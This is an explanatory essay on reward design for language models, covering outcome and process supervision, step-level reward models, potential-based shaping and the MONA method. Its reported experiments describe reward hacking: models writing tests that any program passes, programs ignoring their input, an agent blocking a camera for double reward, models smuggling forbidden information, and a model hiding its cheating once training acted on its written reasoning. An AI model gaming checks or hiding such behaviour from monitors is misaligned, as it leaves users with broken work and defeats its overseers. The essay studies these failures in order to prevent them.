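Gupta suggests dropping the highest and lowest grades before averaging. If the developer drops the top and bottom 6% in this example, the inflated grades disappear and the honest response wins again. But with those percentages, Gupta's proof guarantees this result only if the honest response is better by more than 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and here the difference is 0.02. Trimming may often work in cases the proof doesn't cover, but someone would have to test that.

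### What developers used in 2026

| Signal | What it depends on | How soon | What it measures | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | A heart on a message | Often as the conversation ends | Approval | Live test at Meta, 2025 |
| Cursor Tab | Accepting a suggestion | When it appears | Expected usefulness | Product |
| Composer | Users' responses to edits | Within an hour | Use and satisfaction | Product |
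| Wu and colleagues | How the conversation goes | Up to three simulated turns | Task success, time and engagement | Research |
| Liang and colleagues | A rating after a purchase | After a simulated purchase | Satisfaction with the result | Research |
| Gupta | What happens to simulated users | As far as the simulation runs | Benefit, if the simulation is accurate | Theory |

Cursor's post on Composer is the clearest evidence of a developer training on later events in 2026, but most of Composer's training took place in simulated coding environments. For a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor describes deleting a feature from a working program, asking the model to rebuild it, and using the program's tests as the reward, so no user is involved in the score.

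User behaviour can also decide which finished model a company releases. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the Copilot feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. It tests candidates offline and has its own staff use them before running live comparisons with users. OpenAI went further in 2025 by including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the training reward for a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew because the model flattered users.

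Cursor expects its feedback to come later as Composer takes on longer jobs. Users might return only every few hours and would then judge a complete result instead of a single edit. But Jackson and colleagues also want each version to learn from its own behaviour, because data from older versions makes training harder and increases the risk of over-optimising the reward. At one release every five hours, feedback on a bug found after a week would arrive about 34 versions late, and feedback on a security hole found after a year would arrive about 1,750 versions late.

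## What process supervision and outcome supervision each reward

Composer 2.5 gets some of its reward from running a program's tests, which give a result long before any user could find a bug. Researchers call this outcome supervision because the score depends only on how an attempt ends. In machine learning, "outcome" means the result of the attempt, whereas in ethics it means the consequences of an act. A reward can therefore depend on whether a program passes its tests without depending on what happens when people use it.

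### Two meanings of "outcome"

In machine learning, "outcome" means the final answer or end state of an attempt, while in ethics it means what follows in the world. In one problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a fraction equals 2/5, its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the task is to find the numerator. A model writes a few lines of algebra and ends with 14. A program compares this with the answer key and gives a reward of 1. This is outcome supervision, but the response has not yet had any effect in the world. The number 14 is part of the response and would be correct even if nobody read it.

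Running a program comes closer to a consequence, because the execution happens after the model writes the code and as a result of it. But if the tests always run on the same isolated machine, the program's text determines the result, and a patient reader could work it out in advance. An agent that books a flight changes something outside its own output, and its success may depend on whether another customer buys the last seat first.

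The earlier test for a realised-consequence score was to keep the response the same and change what happens afterwards. It separates these cases:

| What training checks | Can the score change while the response stays the same? |
|---|---|
| A final answer, against a key | No |
| A program, against fixed tests | Only if something on the test machine changes |
| Bookings or files after an agent has acted | Yes |
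| Profits a year after a business recommendation | Yes |

A reward from an answer key isn't preference-based, since no rater compares anything. Of the four kinds of score, it is most like a rule score whose only rule is to match the key.

Standard RLHF gives one score to a whole response, so *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) classes it as a method that rewards only outcomes. This is correct in the machine-learning sense of "outcome", which is the finished response, but not in the ethical sense, which is what the response causes.

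### Answers that a program can check

Training on checked answers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, May 2026) called it a core driver of progress in reasoning models. In a popular version, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong. The algorithm then compares each attempt's score with the group's average.

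Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are right, so the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and becomes more likely, and each wrong one gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. The algorithm also divides by the spread of the scores, which changes the size of these numbers but not their sign. Every word in an attempt gets that attempt's number. If a right attempt contains a clever substitution, an unnecessary step and a false statement that didn't make the answer wrong, training makes all three more likely.

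If all 8 attempts fail, the average is 0, every attempt gets 0, and the model learns nothing from the reward. With a chance p of success on each of G attempts, the chance that all the scores are the same is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model solves a problem half the time, the chance that all 8 attempts fail is less than 1%. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, the chance is about 66%. The model therefore learns least from the hardest problems. Agrawal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of mathematics problems. Before training, every attempt failed on 41.7% of the problems in one set and 79.2% in the other. After a full pass through the data, the figures were still 39.3% and 77.5%.

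Process supervision scores the separate steps of an attempt. This could help with both difficulties, because a failed attempt may contain good steps and a successful one may contain bad steps. Early advocates also wanted process supervision because many important tasks have no answer key.

### The early case for supervising process

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, an organisation building an AI research assistant, argued that developers should supervise how a system works rather than the results it gets. In one of their examples, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and the parts, even though nobody had watched one do so. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted AI to help with questions such as the effects of a vaccine over decades, where results arrive too late to train on. If developers could break such a question into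 short steps that people know how to judge, they could train on the steps.

They also argued that process supervision is safer. They expected, as Byrnes later did, that a capable enough system would raise any measure of results without improving the results themselves, for example by tampering with sensors. A system trained on steps that people understand has less opportunity to do this.

In their example of an AI business adviser, outcome supervision means training it to make decisions that look good in hindsight, judged by returns. Process supervision means training it to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight, after a thorough evaluation with the help of AI tools. Here "outcome" has its ethical meaning, since the returns come from the world. And the supervisor who approves a product launch in foresight is presumably thinking about how it will sell. So process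 supervision of this kind can be a forecast score, much like the approval that Christiano's overseer gives. (The MONA training method applies a similar idea.)

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) also argue in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could gain by nudging them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead score each action separately, a later change in users' tastes doesn't affect the score of the action that caused it. The assistant might still change their tastes, but training would no longer reward it for doing so.

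Process supervision also requires people who can tell a good step from a bad one. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where developers can measure a layout's area and power consumption, but only an expert could judge whether each placement was sensible. They suggest using outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and judging the process elsewhere. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that training on outcomes is very attractive, because it will almost always do better on any single measure. Developers have since moved a long way toward training on outcomes in mathematics and programming, where good measures exist.

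### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of the two methods on a language task. They used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with whole-number answers, and a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained one version with process supervision by having it imitate full solutions written by people. Another version, trained with outcome supervision, started with five worked examples in its prompt, wrote its own solutions, and learned from those that ended in the right answer.

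One study measured how often a model's final answer was wrong, then had people look for wrong steps in solutions with right answers. In one such solution, the model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. It correctly found that he uses 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2, and got the right answer, 12.

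| Training | Wrong final answer | Wrong steps, among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate people's solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Reward right answers, then pick solutions with an outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Train on the outcome-trained reward model's scores | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitate people, then train on a step-trained reward model's scores | 12.9% | 3.8% |

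In the first two rows, the model's answer comes from a vote among 96 attempts, and in the others a reward model helps choose it. The first two versions reached the right answer about equally often, although outcome supervision needed people to write only a few characters per problem, while imitation needed a full solution. But the version trained only on answers had faulty reasoning behind more of its right answers (19.8%, against 11.4% for imitation). Raters often disagreed about what was a mistake. If a step counts as wrong only when both raters say so, the rates fall to 7.9% and 4.8%, and the version trained only on answers still has the higher one.

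The fourth row is more surprising because training on the reward model's scores seemed to improve the steps, even though that model was trained only on whether each solution ended in the right answer. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that it's easier for a model to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. However, the improvement from 12.4% to 5.5% is less certain than it looks, because there is no improvement when counting only mistakes that both raters marked (2.1% and 2.6%).

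Uesato and colleagues also warn that mathematics is an unusually favourable case, since a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can increase the reward, as manipulation may when the reward is based on users' satisfaction.

### A judge trained on 800,000 steps

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. They had a version of GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions to competition problems from the MATH benchmark. People marked each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, and produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly showed them solutions with wrong answers that the current reward model rated highly, because the model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each.

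The trained reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution of ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being correct, scores 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60. If one of those steps had a 10% chance instead, the score would fall to about 0.06.

When asked to choose the best of many solutions to each of 500 new problems, the step-trained reward model chose one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, clearly better than a reward model trained only on final answers. On recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for a simple majority vote.

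The two large reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions and changed only the labels. The step labels still worked best. The researchers think this is because most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake, and a label on the whole solution doesn't show where it is.

The researchers didn't use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment tested how well each reward model chose solutions, not what a policy would learn from it. They also judged success by final answers. Step labels worked better for finding right answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether they reward anything besides reaching a right answer.

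### Sound steps and promising steps

A good mark on a step could mean that the step is valid or that attempts continuing from it tend to succeed. Uesato and colleagues noted in 2022 that someone evaluating steps may be judging the steps themselves or "deferring to evaluations of their resulting outcomes".

Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, built a reward model on the second idea, which removes the need for human labels. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate this, a second model takes the solution up to and including that step and finishes it N times. The "soft" estimate is

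number of continuations that reach the right answer / N

while the "hard" estimate is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does.

Suppose the problem is to find the value of (x² − 9)/(x − 3) when x = 5. The answer is 16/2 = 8. A solution begins by restating the problem, and 6 of 8 continuations from that point reach the correct answer. The next step divides the fraction term by term, using x²/x = x and −9/−3 = 3 to get x + 3. This breaks a rule of algebra. The same method would turn (x² − 10)/(x − 2) into x + 5, which is 10 when x = 5, although the true value is 5. But x + 3 happens to be right for the original problem and leaves only an easy sum, and 7 of 8 continuations from this step reach the correct answer.

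| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Soft estimate | 6/8 = 0.75 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| Hard estimate | 1 | 1 |
| Judgement of soundness | sound so far | unsound |

A reward for improving the soft estimate pays 0.125 for the false step. The hard estimate, which Shao and colleagues used in training because it was simpler to implement, gives full marks both before and after. Someone who checks the algebra rejects the step. (With only 8 continuations, a rise from 6 to 7 could easily be chance, so suppose that the true rates are 75% and 87.5%.)

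The soundness judgement is a rule score based on the rules of algebra. The success estimate is the second model's forecast of how the attempt will end, made by trying to complete it. It resembles the advantage from the delivery game, except that it compares a step with what usually happens rather than with the best move. Developers can tell the two apart by replacing the second model with one that is better at mathematics. The success estimates will change, because the better model can recover from worse steps, but the soundness judgements will not, because the algebra is the same.

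Hard estimates can also get worse as the number of continuations grows, because a single success marks a bad step as good. If a bad step leaves a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, at least one of 4 continuations succeeds 34% of the time, and at least one of 8 succeeds 57%. Shao and colleagues compared their hard labels with human labels on 160 steps and found 86% agreement with 4 continuations and lower agreement with more continuations.

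Even so, the method improves models' problem-solving. Rewarding each step raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when a reward model judged only the whole solution. Shao and colleagues' reward model was also better at choosing solutions to MATH problems than one trained on OpenAI's human labels. They attribute this partly to having four times as much data, from models more like the ones they tested.

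The ranking reverses when the task is to find mistakes. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) report results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 28.9 out of 100, while the same base model trained on OpenAI's human labels scored 56.5. The two sets of labels differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with success estimates overlooking unsound steps that don't lower the chance of a correct answer.

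Human labels also reflect more than whether a step is sound. Lightman and colleagues told people to mark a step positive only if it was correct and made progress towards the solution, and showed them the right answer. Uesato and colleagues told people to look for the first step that was incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the solution. A step such as "7 is a prime number" may be true but useless, and a labeller has to consider where the solution is going to see that it is useless.

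Soundness is harder to define for an agent's actions than for steps in algebra, because no rules of validity determine whether an agent should open the third search result or the fourth. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers must therefore estimate whether an agent's action was correct from its eventual outcome. The paper favors having a program check each step against a formal specification, but this can verify only what someone was able to specify.

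### When step rewards change what is best

Process supervision might simply deliver the same message as outcome supervision sooner, or it might reward something different. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, proved in October 2026 exactly when maximising step rewards also maximises the final outcome. Let h be everything that has happened so far in an attempt. Let A_step(h) be the actions that allow the highest expected total of step rewards from there on, and A_out(h) the actions that allow the best expected final outcome. Then every way of maximising step rewards also maximises the outcome if and only if

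A_step(h) is contained in A_out(h), for every h

The condition applies to totals, so a low-scoring step can still be the right one if it leads to better steps later.

Suppose an agent has two lookups to find out when a bridge opened, and its current guess has a 20% chance of being right. Checking an encyclopaedia would raise this to 60%, and the second lookup couldn't raise it further. Alternatively, the agent could look up the catalogue number of the bridge's file, which tells it nothing about the date, and then use the number to read the file, which would raise the chance to 100%. If each step's reward is the immediate gain in the chance of a right answer, the encyclopaedia lookup gets 0.4 and the catalogue lookup gets 0. An agent that considers only the next reward picks the encyclopaedia, although starting with the catalogue leads to a better outcome.

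If the agent also counts the following reward, multiplied by the discount factor γ, the encyclopaedia is still worth 0.4, but the catalogue is worth 0 + 0.8γ. When γ is above 0.5, the catalogue is worth more and the condition holds for this choice.

Wu, Wang and Yao found the same kind of switch in trained models. In their game, an agent pays to use tools that give clues about a hidden target, then guesses the target. Models trained on the final result behaved most like a planner that considers the whole game, while models trained on immediate progress behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead. As γ rose, the trained models shifted from looking one step ahead to planning the whole game, crossing over between 0.5 and 0.7. The step rewards stopped breaking the condition between 0.9 and 0.95. A small language model that read about the tools in ordinary English also showed the contrast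 between the two kinds of training.

There is a way to add step rewards that never breaks the condition, called potential-based shaping. The developer gives each situation a number Φ, its potential, which can be any measure of how promising it looks. Each step then earns the change in potential,

Φ(after) − Φ(before)

and the last step also earns the reward R for the outcome. The potential after the last step must be 0. When we add up the steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave

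total = R − Φ(start)

The agent can't change Φ(start), so whatever gives the highest total also gives the highest R. One could pay a hiker a dollar for each metre climbed and charge a dollar for each metre descended. Walking in circles would earn nothing. (If later rewards count for less, the formula multiplies Φ(after) by the same discount.)

In the algebra example, let Φ be the success rate of the continuations. The false step raises Φ from 0.75 to 0.875 and earns 0.125. Giving the right answer then earns 1 − 0.875 = 0.125, for a total of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. A solution that factorised x² − 9 correctly and also reached 8 would get the same total. Shaping thus gives the model more frequent feedback without changing what the outcome reward favours, and the outcome reward does not penalise the false step.

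A reward for soundness can break the condition. If a right answer earns 1 and each unsound step loses 0.5, a valid method that is right 80% of the time averages 0.8, while a method with one unsound step that is right 90% of the time averages 0.4. Maximising the reward then no longer maximises right answers. Someone who thinks only right answers matter would see this as a defect, but it is the purpose of supervising the steps for someone who wants to stop an assistant from winning high ratings by manipulation. If both methods are right 90% of the time, the penalty only breaks a tie, which the condition allows.

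The theorem describes the best possible behaviour under each reward but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Wu, Wang and Yao tested the theorem only in small games with hand-written step rewards, and a learned model that scores steps could make less predictable errors.

### Step-checkers from outcome rewards alone

Uesato and colleagues found that a reward model trained on final answers picked up some ability to judge steps. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues turned this into a training method. A model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then judges whether the whole solution is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if that last verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it marked the steps.

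Training with 3,200 solutions still raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. Its new score was well above that of Claude Opus 4.7 without special training (79.3) and a little below that of OpenAI's o1-mini (87.9). The score rose because checking steps carefully leads to more correct verdicts, so training reinforces careful checking.

Fan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much the model's written thinking must reveal about the steps:

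I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the written thinking Z carries about the true step labels Y, beyond R, what the model could tell at first glance. On the right, H(D | R) is how uncertain the verdict D is at first glance, and H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty corresponding to the model's error rate P_e. The last term is how uncertain the verdict remains for someone who knows which steps are valid.

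Suppose the verdict looks like a coin toss at first glance, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Suppose also that the model's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, which corresponds to 0.47 bits, and that knowing the steps leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the verdict. The thinking must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If knowing the steps left 0.6 bits of uncertainty, the lower bound would be negative, and the thinking might contain no information about the steps.

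So the method depends on good steps usually leading to good outcomes, and bad steps to bad ones. This holds in most mathematics but less often in tasks for agents, where a clumsy series of actions can succeed and a sensible one can fail. On a benchmark of agents' actions, the same model improved only from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding the first error.

### Rewarding what the model writes

When training rewards a judge's scores for individual steps, the policy may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues trained models on a learned judge's combined step scores, and the scores rose while the proportion of correct answers stayed flat. Their method, VeriGate, uses the answer key when some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, and uses the judge only when all attempts fail. They report that VeriGate raised average accuracy by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model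 and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with training on answers alone or on the judge's combined scores.

Step rewards can also go wrong without a learned judge. Palandye and colleagues trained a very small model to match the calculations in reference solutions to GSM8K problems. It got 63.7% of final answers right, compared with 53.8% for a model trained only on answers. But in a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the other model. It wrote long solutions that sometimes repeated steps or contradicted themselves, since each matching calculation earned credit even if the solution was incoherent. When the final answer made up a tenth of the reward, 60% of solutions were well formed. The sample is too small to put much weight on the exact percentages of well-formed solutions.

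In all these experiments, the "process" is the text the model writes. Uesato and colleagues caution that this text need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens inside the network. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run in which training acted directly on the written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Over the run, words about cheating to get reward became 61% rarer, while signs of such cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

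## Foresight supplied by approval: the MONA experiments

Scoring each step of an attempt doesn't stop a model from using an early step to make later rewards easier to get. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its final reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes. If training adds the rewards for both steps together, the model gains by writing tests that almost any program would pass, even if a rater checks that every test is correct.

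*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Google DeepMind for removing that gain. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer, either a person or another model, scores each action partly on how much it seems likely to help later. Training makes the action more or less likely based only on that score, ignoring all later rewards.

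### Two sources of foresight

There are two ways reinforcement learning can produce an agent that acts with the future in mind. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call them "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward" in a blog post also titled *MONA*.

Foresight-via-optimization comes from adding up rewards over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a with the highest immediate reward plus expected later rewards:

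r(s_i, a) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j)], summed over all later steps j

Here s_i is the situation at step i, γ is the discount factor, and E is an average over the possible courses of events. If an action at step 1 raises the agent's reward at step 10, training makes that action more likely, even if nobody understands why it worked.

Foresight-via-reward comes from whoever gives the score. MONA relies on this kind alone, so the agent learns to maximise immediate reward plus approval:

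r_I(s_i, a) + r_A(s_i, a)

The approval, r_A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The formula leaves out later rewards, which has the same effect as setting γ to 0.

When the agent with two lookups has to find out when a bridge opened, immediate reward alone favours the encyclopaedia, which earns 0.4, while looking up the file's catalogue number earns 0. But an overseer who knows how archives work can see that the catalogue number leads to the file, and can give that lookup an approval of 0.8. The agent then learns to choose it, even though training never passes reward from the second lookup back to the first.

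Standard RLHF has much the same structure as MONA, since each reply gets one score and later events don't affect it. If raters choose by advantage, as Knox and colleagues suggest, their choices already work like approval.

### Judging without waiting to see

Approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action. The overseer can ask the agent to explain its plan, or spend months researching the likely effects, but can't wait to see how the plan turns out. This rule excludes step labels like those in Math-Shepherd, which come from completing a partial solution several times and counting the successes.

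Real events can still affect the scores of later actions. In the comments on the blog post, Shah discusses an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu" when the agent needed "Book". At the next step the overseer sees the menu page and approves going back. The wrong click keeps its high score, but the agent still gets to the booking page. To prevent such mistakes, Shah would also let the overseer see the page that each click immediately opens, so in practice the rule may apply only to what happens after that page opens.

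Farquhar and colleagues use a theorem to show that the rule and the shorter formula together limit what an agent has an incentive to control. In their diagram, arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trained to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from the current action through every later situation to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only its immediate situation and the two rewards for the current step.

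One of those two rewards is the approval, so the agent can gain by making the overseer believe an action will turn out well. But it can't gain at step 1 by preparing to fool the overseer at step 5. The theorem is about what training rewards. Turner's distinction between reward and goals implies that it doesn't establish what the trained model will try to do.

### Tests that any program would pass

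In the main experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a simple programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. A separate copy of the model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. The first model then wrote a program, and its reward for this step was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as this reward.

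Suppose thorough tests and easy tests are equally correct and each earn 0.1, and the program passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Ignoring the length penalty, the rewards total 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for easy tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours easy tests. Under MONA, the first step earns 0.1 either way.

The researchers trained ten models with each method, using identical rewards. After about 500 training steps, the models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had begun to cheat. Given the task of writing a program that sorts a list, one of them wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list.

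Leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters. At a penalty of 0.002 per character, that raised the reward by only 0.016, though the shorter program was also less likely to contain mistakes. Later in training, the cheating models wrote programs that ignored the input and always returned the same value.

Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher on the training reward, but the MONA models did better on separate tests that neither kind had seen. Although both kinds tried writing easy tests during training, only ordinary training reinforced this behavior. A judge scored the first step in ordinary training too, so step-level rewards alone did not prevent the cheating.

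The experiment doesn't show that approval taught the model to write thorough tests, because the judge gave no credit for thoroughness. MONA only removed the reason to make the tests easier, and the model presumably kept habits from earlier training. The researchers also had to tell the model it was a "bad programmer", because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it. They suspect this subtly affected what it learned.

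A second experiment, in which a model prepared a summary and then used it to make a decision, had a similar result. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to pass itself information it was not supposed to use, and MONA did not.

### Blocking the camera

The remaining experiment used a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and get the reward twice.

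The agent receives 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each move. If the intended solution takes 8 moves, its total reward is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. If blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes 20 moves, the total is 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. The designers' intended reward, which the agent never receives, subtracts 1 for the second box, so the total for the trick under that reward is 1 − 1 − 0.20 = −0.20.

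The researchers calculated approval as the total reward that an agent playing as intended could expect from each position. They then varied the number of steps over which training summed rewards. With one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box, while with longer horizons it learned to block the camera.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports how large the difference is for agents controlled by small neural networks. After ordinary training, the agents blocked the camera and took the extra reward in 91.5% of games, and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath took these numbers from data DeepMind had released, so they are not an independent replication.

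A MONA agent might avoid the trick only because it never discovers it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started training from an agent that always cheated. Under MONA, the agent stopped cheating and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed.

Overseers make mistakes, so the researchers also added random errors to the approval. The more accurate the approval, the more reliably the MONA agent solved the task. With large errors, the agent performed well only when training added up rewards over more steps, but at some horizons it still did so without cheating. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it cheated less than with very noisy approval. In this game, approval mainly made the agent competent, and the short horizon kept it from cheating.

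These overseers used a perfect calculation with errors added. A real overseer has to learn what to approve, and Heath tried a simple version of this. One classifier estimated how likely a move was to belong to intended play, another estimated how likely it was to belong to cheating, and the difference between the two estimates became the approval. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. It is still unknown whether learned approval would stay safe with full training.

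### Approval that depends on outcomes

An obvious way to improve approval is to base it on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the summary task. They gave each summary to a frozen model, which training no longer changed, and used the reward its decision earned as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries that steered the frozen model towards decisions based on the forbidden information. Training still ignored later rewards, but the approval now included one, so the cheating returned.

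The researchers list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer decides | What approval depends on |
|---|---|
| Imagine finishing the task personally after this action | Overseer's forecast |
| Predict how useful the action will be to the agent | Overseer's forecast |
| Ask a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Someone else's forecast |
| Finish the task personally and look at the reward | Result of the overseer's own attempt |
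| Let the agent finish in a simulator | Simulated result |
| Let the agent finish in the real world | Actual result |

The prediction market is risky because even a perfect forecast of a flawed reward encourages the same cheating as the reward itself. In the test-writing task, traders who bet on the final reward would notice that easy tests lead to high rewards, and would bid up the price of those tests without telling anyone why. MONA's safety depends on overseers who approve only of plans they understand and want.

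MONA and hindsight feedback address different problems, although their results seem to conflict. Liang and colleagues found that assistants gave better advice when raters learned how a purchase had turned out. In the television shop, the assistant lied in a single conversation, and raters could recognize the lie once they learned the outcome. MONA would not have helped, because a customer who believed the lie would still have approved of the advice. In the summary task, the result was misleading because a high reward could come from using forbidden information. Farquhar and colleagues think foresight will be safer for future systems that outperform people, with other methods used against single-step deception. Their experiment supports the warning about hindsight, but they didn't compare the two approaches on advice.

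### What a score is about and how consequences reach training

A rater may judge whether an action will help later, but that is separate from whether later events can change how training treats the action. In the test-writing experiment, the researchers kept the scores the same and changed only whether the second reward counted towards the first step. This turned sensible tests into useless ones.

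All four combinations are possible:

| | Later events don't affect training on the action | Later events do affect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Score is about consequences** | An overseer predicts whether a lookup will help | An agent earns money for a delivery ten moves later |
| **Score is about something else** | A rater checks a single reply against a rule | A rater checks every turn against a rule, and training adds up the scores |

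As an example of the last combination, suppose an assistant earns 1 for every turn in which it keeps the ban on recommending single shares. A user mentions the stock market. If the assistant discusses it, the user will ask for a company's name on the next turn, and half the time the assistant will break the ban by giving one, so the expected total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If it changes the subject, the expected total is 1 + 1 = 2. Training on the total therefore teaches the assistant to avoid the stock market, although the rule doesn't forbid the topic and no rater was thinking about consequences. Training on each turn separately doesn't create this incentive.

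A forecast score in standard RLHF has the opposite combination. Raters may think hard about what users will do, but the model can't learn a strategy that works by changing what users do later unless raters anticipate it and approve. The model can still learn wording that makes raters too optimistic, as with the confident pitch for the single share.

### What MONA gives up

The same restriction also makes an agent less likely to learn good strategies whose value overseers can't foresee. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo program played Move 37, which top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. Silver and Sutton object to having experts judge actions in advance for this reason.

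In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward is flawed, a baffling strategy that scores highly might be brilliant or might exploit the flaw, and overseers may be unable to tell which.

A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects the results an expert would expect to get after each action, MONA earns at least as much reward as perfect imitation of the expert. For example, a chess expert who always plays the same opening might correctly rate another one higher when asked. A MONA agent would then play the better opening instead of copying the expert's habit, as an imitator would.

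MONA does not prevent cheating within one step. In the test-writing task, some models wrote programs that recognised each expected test and returned a stored answer. The length penalty, not MONA, discouraged this by removing any net gain in reward. Flattery is also a single-step problem, because an assistant can agree with a user and win approval for it in the same reply.

MONA also doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid longer schemes. Each step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to the overseer, or the model might have unintended goals. Byrnes raises a related worry in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that a set-up meant to produce only short-term desires could also produce long-term ones.

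In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, in which developers could usually detect and correct cheating. They intended it for much more capable agents. Developers would have to choose steps small enough that an overseer could judge them and the agent couldn't do serious damage in any one of them. The researchers don't know how small the steps would have to be for an agent far more capable than people.
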